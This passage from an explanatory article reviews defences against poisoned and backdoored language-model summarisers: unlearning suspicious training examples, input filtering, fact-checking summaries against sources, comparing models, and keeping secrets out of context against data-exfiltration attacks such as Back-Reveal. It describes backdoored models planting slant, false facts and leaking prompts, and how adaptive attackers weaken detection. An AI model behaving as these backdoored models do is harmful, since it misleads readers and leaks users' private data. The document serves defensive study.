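They made the step size α ten times smaller than in the original fine-tuning and took at most 50 steps, because too much unlearning would damage the model. Every ten steps, they checked ROUGE-1 on clean articles and went back to the previous version of the model if the score had fallen below 95% of its original value.

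With 10% of the training data poisoned, this method corrected the targeted misbehaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, and in 85.6% of cases involving altered facts. ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.004. The repaired summarisers also copied less heavily from their sources.

Removing the suspicious examples and fine-tuning again from the start worked better, with 100% recovery. It took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning, and both methods first need about 14 minutes to find the examples. Unlearning therefore saves little time for small summarisers. It makes more sense for larger models, where retraining takes several hours and unlearning takes about eight minutes once the influence scores are ready.

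Thota and Nilizadeh report inconsistent results against attackers who know about the defence. They state that recovery falls to between 78% and 82%, but their detailed results show 89% to 91%, about the same as against an ordinary attack in that test. The detailed results do show worse detection, with the share of poisoned examples found falling from 90.4% to 73.8% when the attacker mixed examples of high, medium and low influence.

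All these models misbehaved without a trigger. Unlearning a backdoor would be harder, because influence scores may miss its poisoned examples. The method is also of little use to someone who downloads a finished model without its training data.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

Other safeguards leave the model unchanged, such as removing suspicious words before the model reads them. Kim and Lee tested ONION, which deletes words that make a text less probable. On Llama 2, it cut the share of rude answers from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was a rare token, but only from 96.3% to 80.6% when the trigger was a whole sentence. ONION would probably leave a company's name in place. A news site could instead replace names with neutral labels before summarising and restore them afterwards, though other details in the article might still identify the company.

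The most direct safeguard against false facts is to compare each summary with its article. Thota and Nilizadeh used AlignScore to do this on training examples, and it seems to have caught 86% to 90% of the altered facts among the suspicious examples they checked.

False alarms may still make such a check a lot of work for editors. Suppose a site produces 10,000 summaries, ten of which contain a planted lie, and the check catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others. An editor would have to read about 500 accurate summaries to find the nine false ones. Checking only names, numbers and dates would reduce the work and also catch ordinary mistakes.

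Checking a summary against its source won't reliably catch a slanted choice of facts. The spun summary called two Scottish places home to some of the country's biggest employers and left out their poverty. It could pass the check because the article may support every word, so an editor would also need to look for what the summary omits.

Comparing summaries from two models could help with both problems. If Tarnbeck Lines withdrew two ferries in one summary and nine in the other, an editor knows to check the article. Tone is harder to compare because clean models also differ, so the site would need to check whether the difference is unusually large for one company. The models must also have separate origins, because two versions of the same download may share a backdoor, and a model trained on another's answers can pick up its slant. None of the repair studies above tested this safeguard.

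### Limiting what a leak can expose

The surest way to protect a password is to keep it out of the model's context. The model can call ordinary software that logs in to a service without showing the model the password. A developer's rules for writing summaries may have to stay in the system prompt, but the developer can write them assuming that strangers will read them. Instructing the model to keep a secret is much weaker protection, because the model receiving that instruction may contain the backdoor.

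Some private data must be in the context, such as a reporter's notes that the model is supposed to search, but the developer can limit where tools send it. A list of approved addresses would block the attacker's server in Back-Reveal, the attack that hid stolen data in web searches, though the paper didn't test this defence. An attacker might still receive the data through an account on an approved email or file-sharing service. The list also doesn't help when the attacker is the user and reads the secret on the screen. An output filter could catch an exact copy of the system prompt there, but not a reworded or encoded one.

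Applications can also ask the user to confirm each outgoing message. This works only if the user sees and understands the full message and its destination. A request to "search the documentation" looks harmless if the application doesn't show that it contains a phone number, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Asking only when a task both reads private data and contacts an outside address would reduce the number of confirmations.

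| Defence | Slanted text | False facts | Leaked prompts and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | Worked on insults and rude answers; no test on subtle slant | Worked on wrong answers to mathematical problems; no test on summaries | No test |
| Unlearning suspicious examples | 83% recovery for reversed sentiment, without a trigger | 86% recovery, without a trigger | No test |
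| Checking a summary against its source | Misses a slanted choice of true facts | Can catch false names, numbers and dates | Might notice text that isn't in the article |
| Comparing models of separate origin | Can show an unusual difference in tone | Can show conflicting facts | Doesn't prevent a leak |
| Keeping secrets out of the context | No effect | No effect | Leaves less to steal |
| Allowing only approved addresses | No effect | No effect | Limits theft through tools, but not leaks to the user |
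| Asking the user to confirm outgoing messages | No effect | No effect | Can stop theft through tools if the user sees what the message contains |
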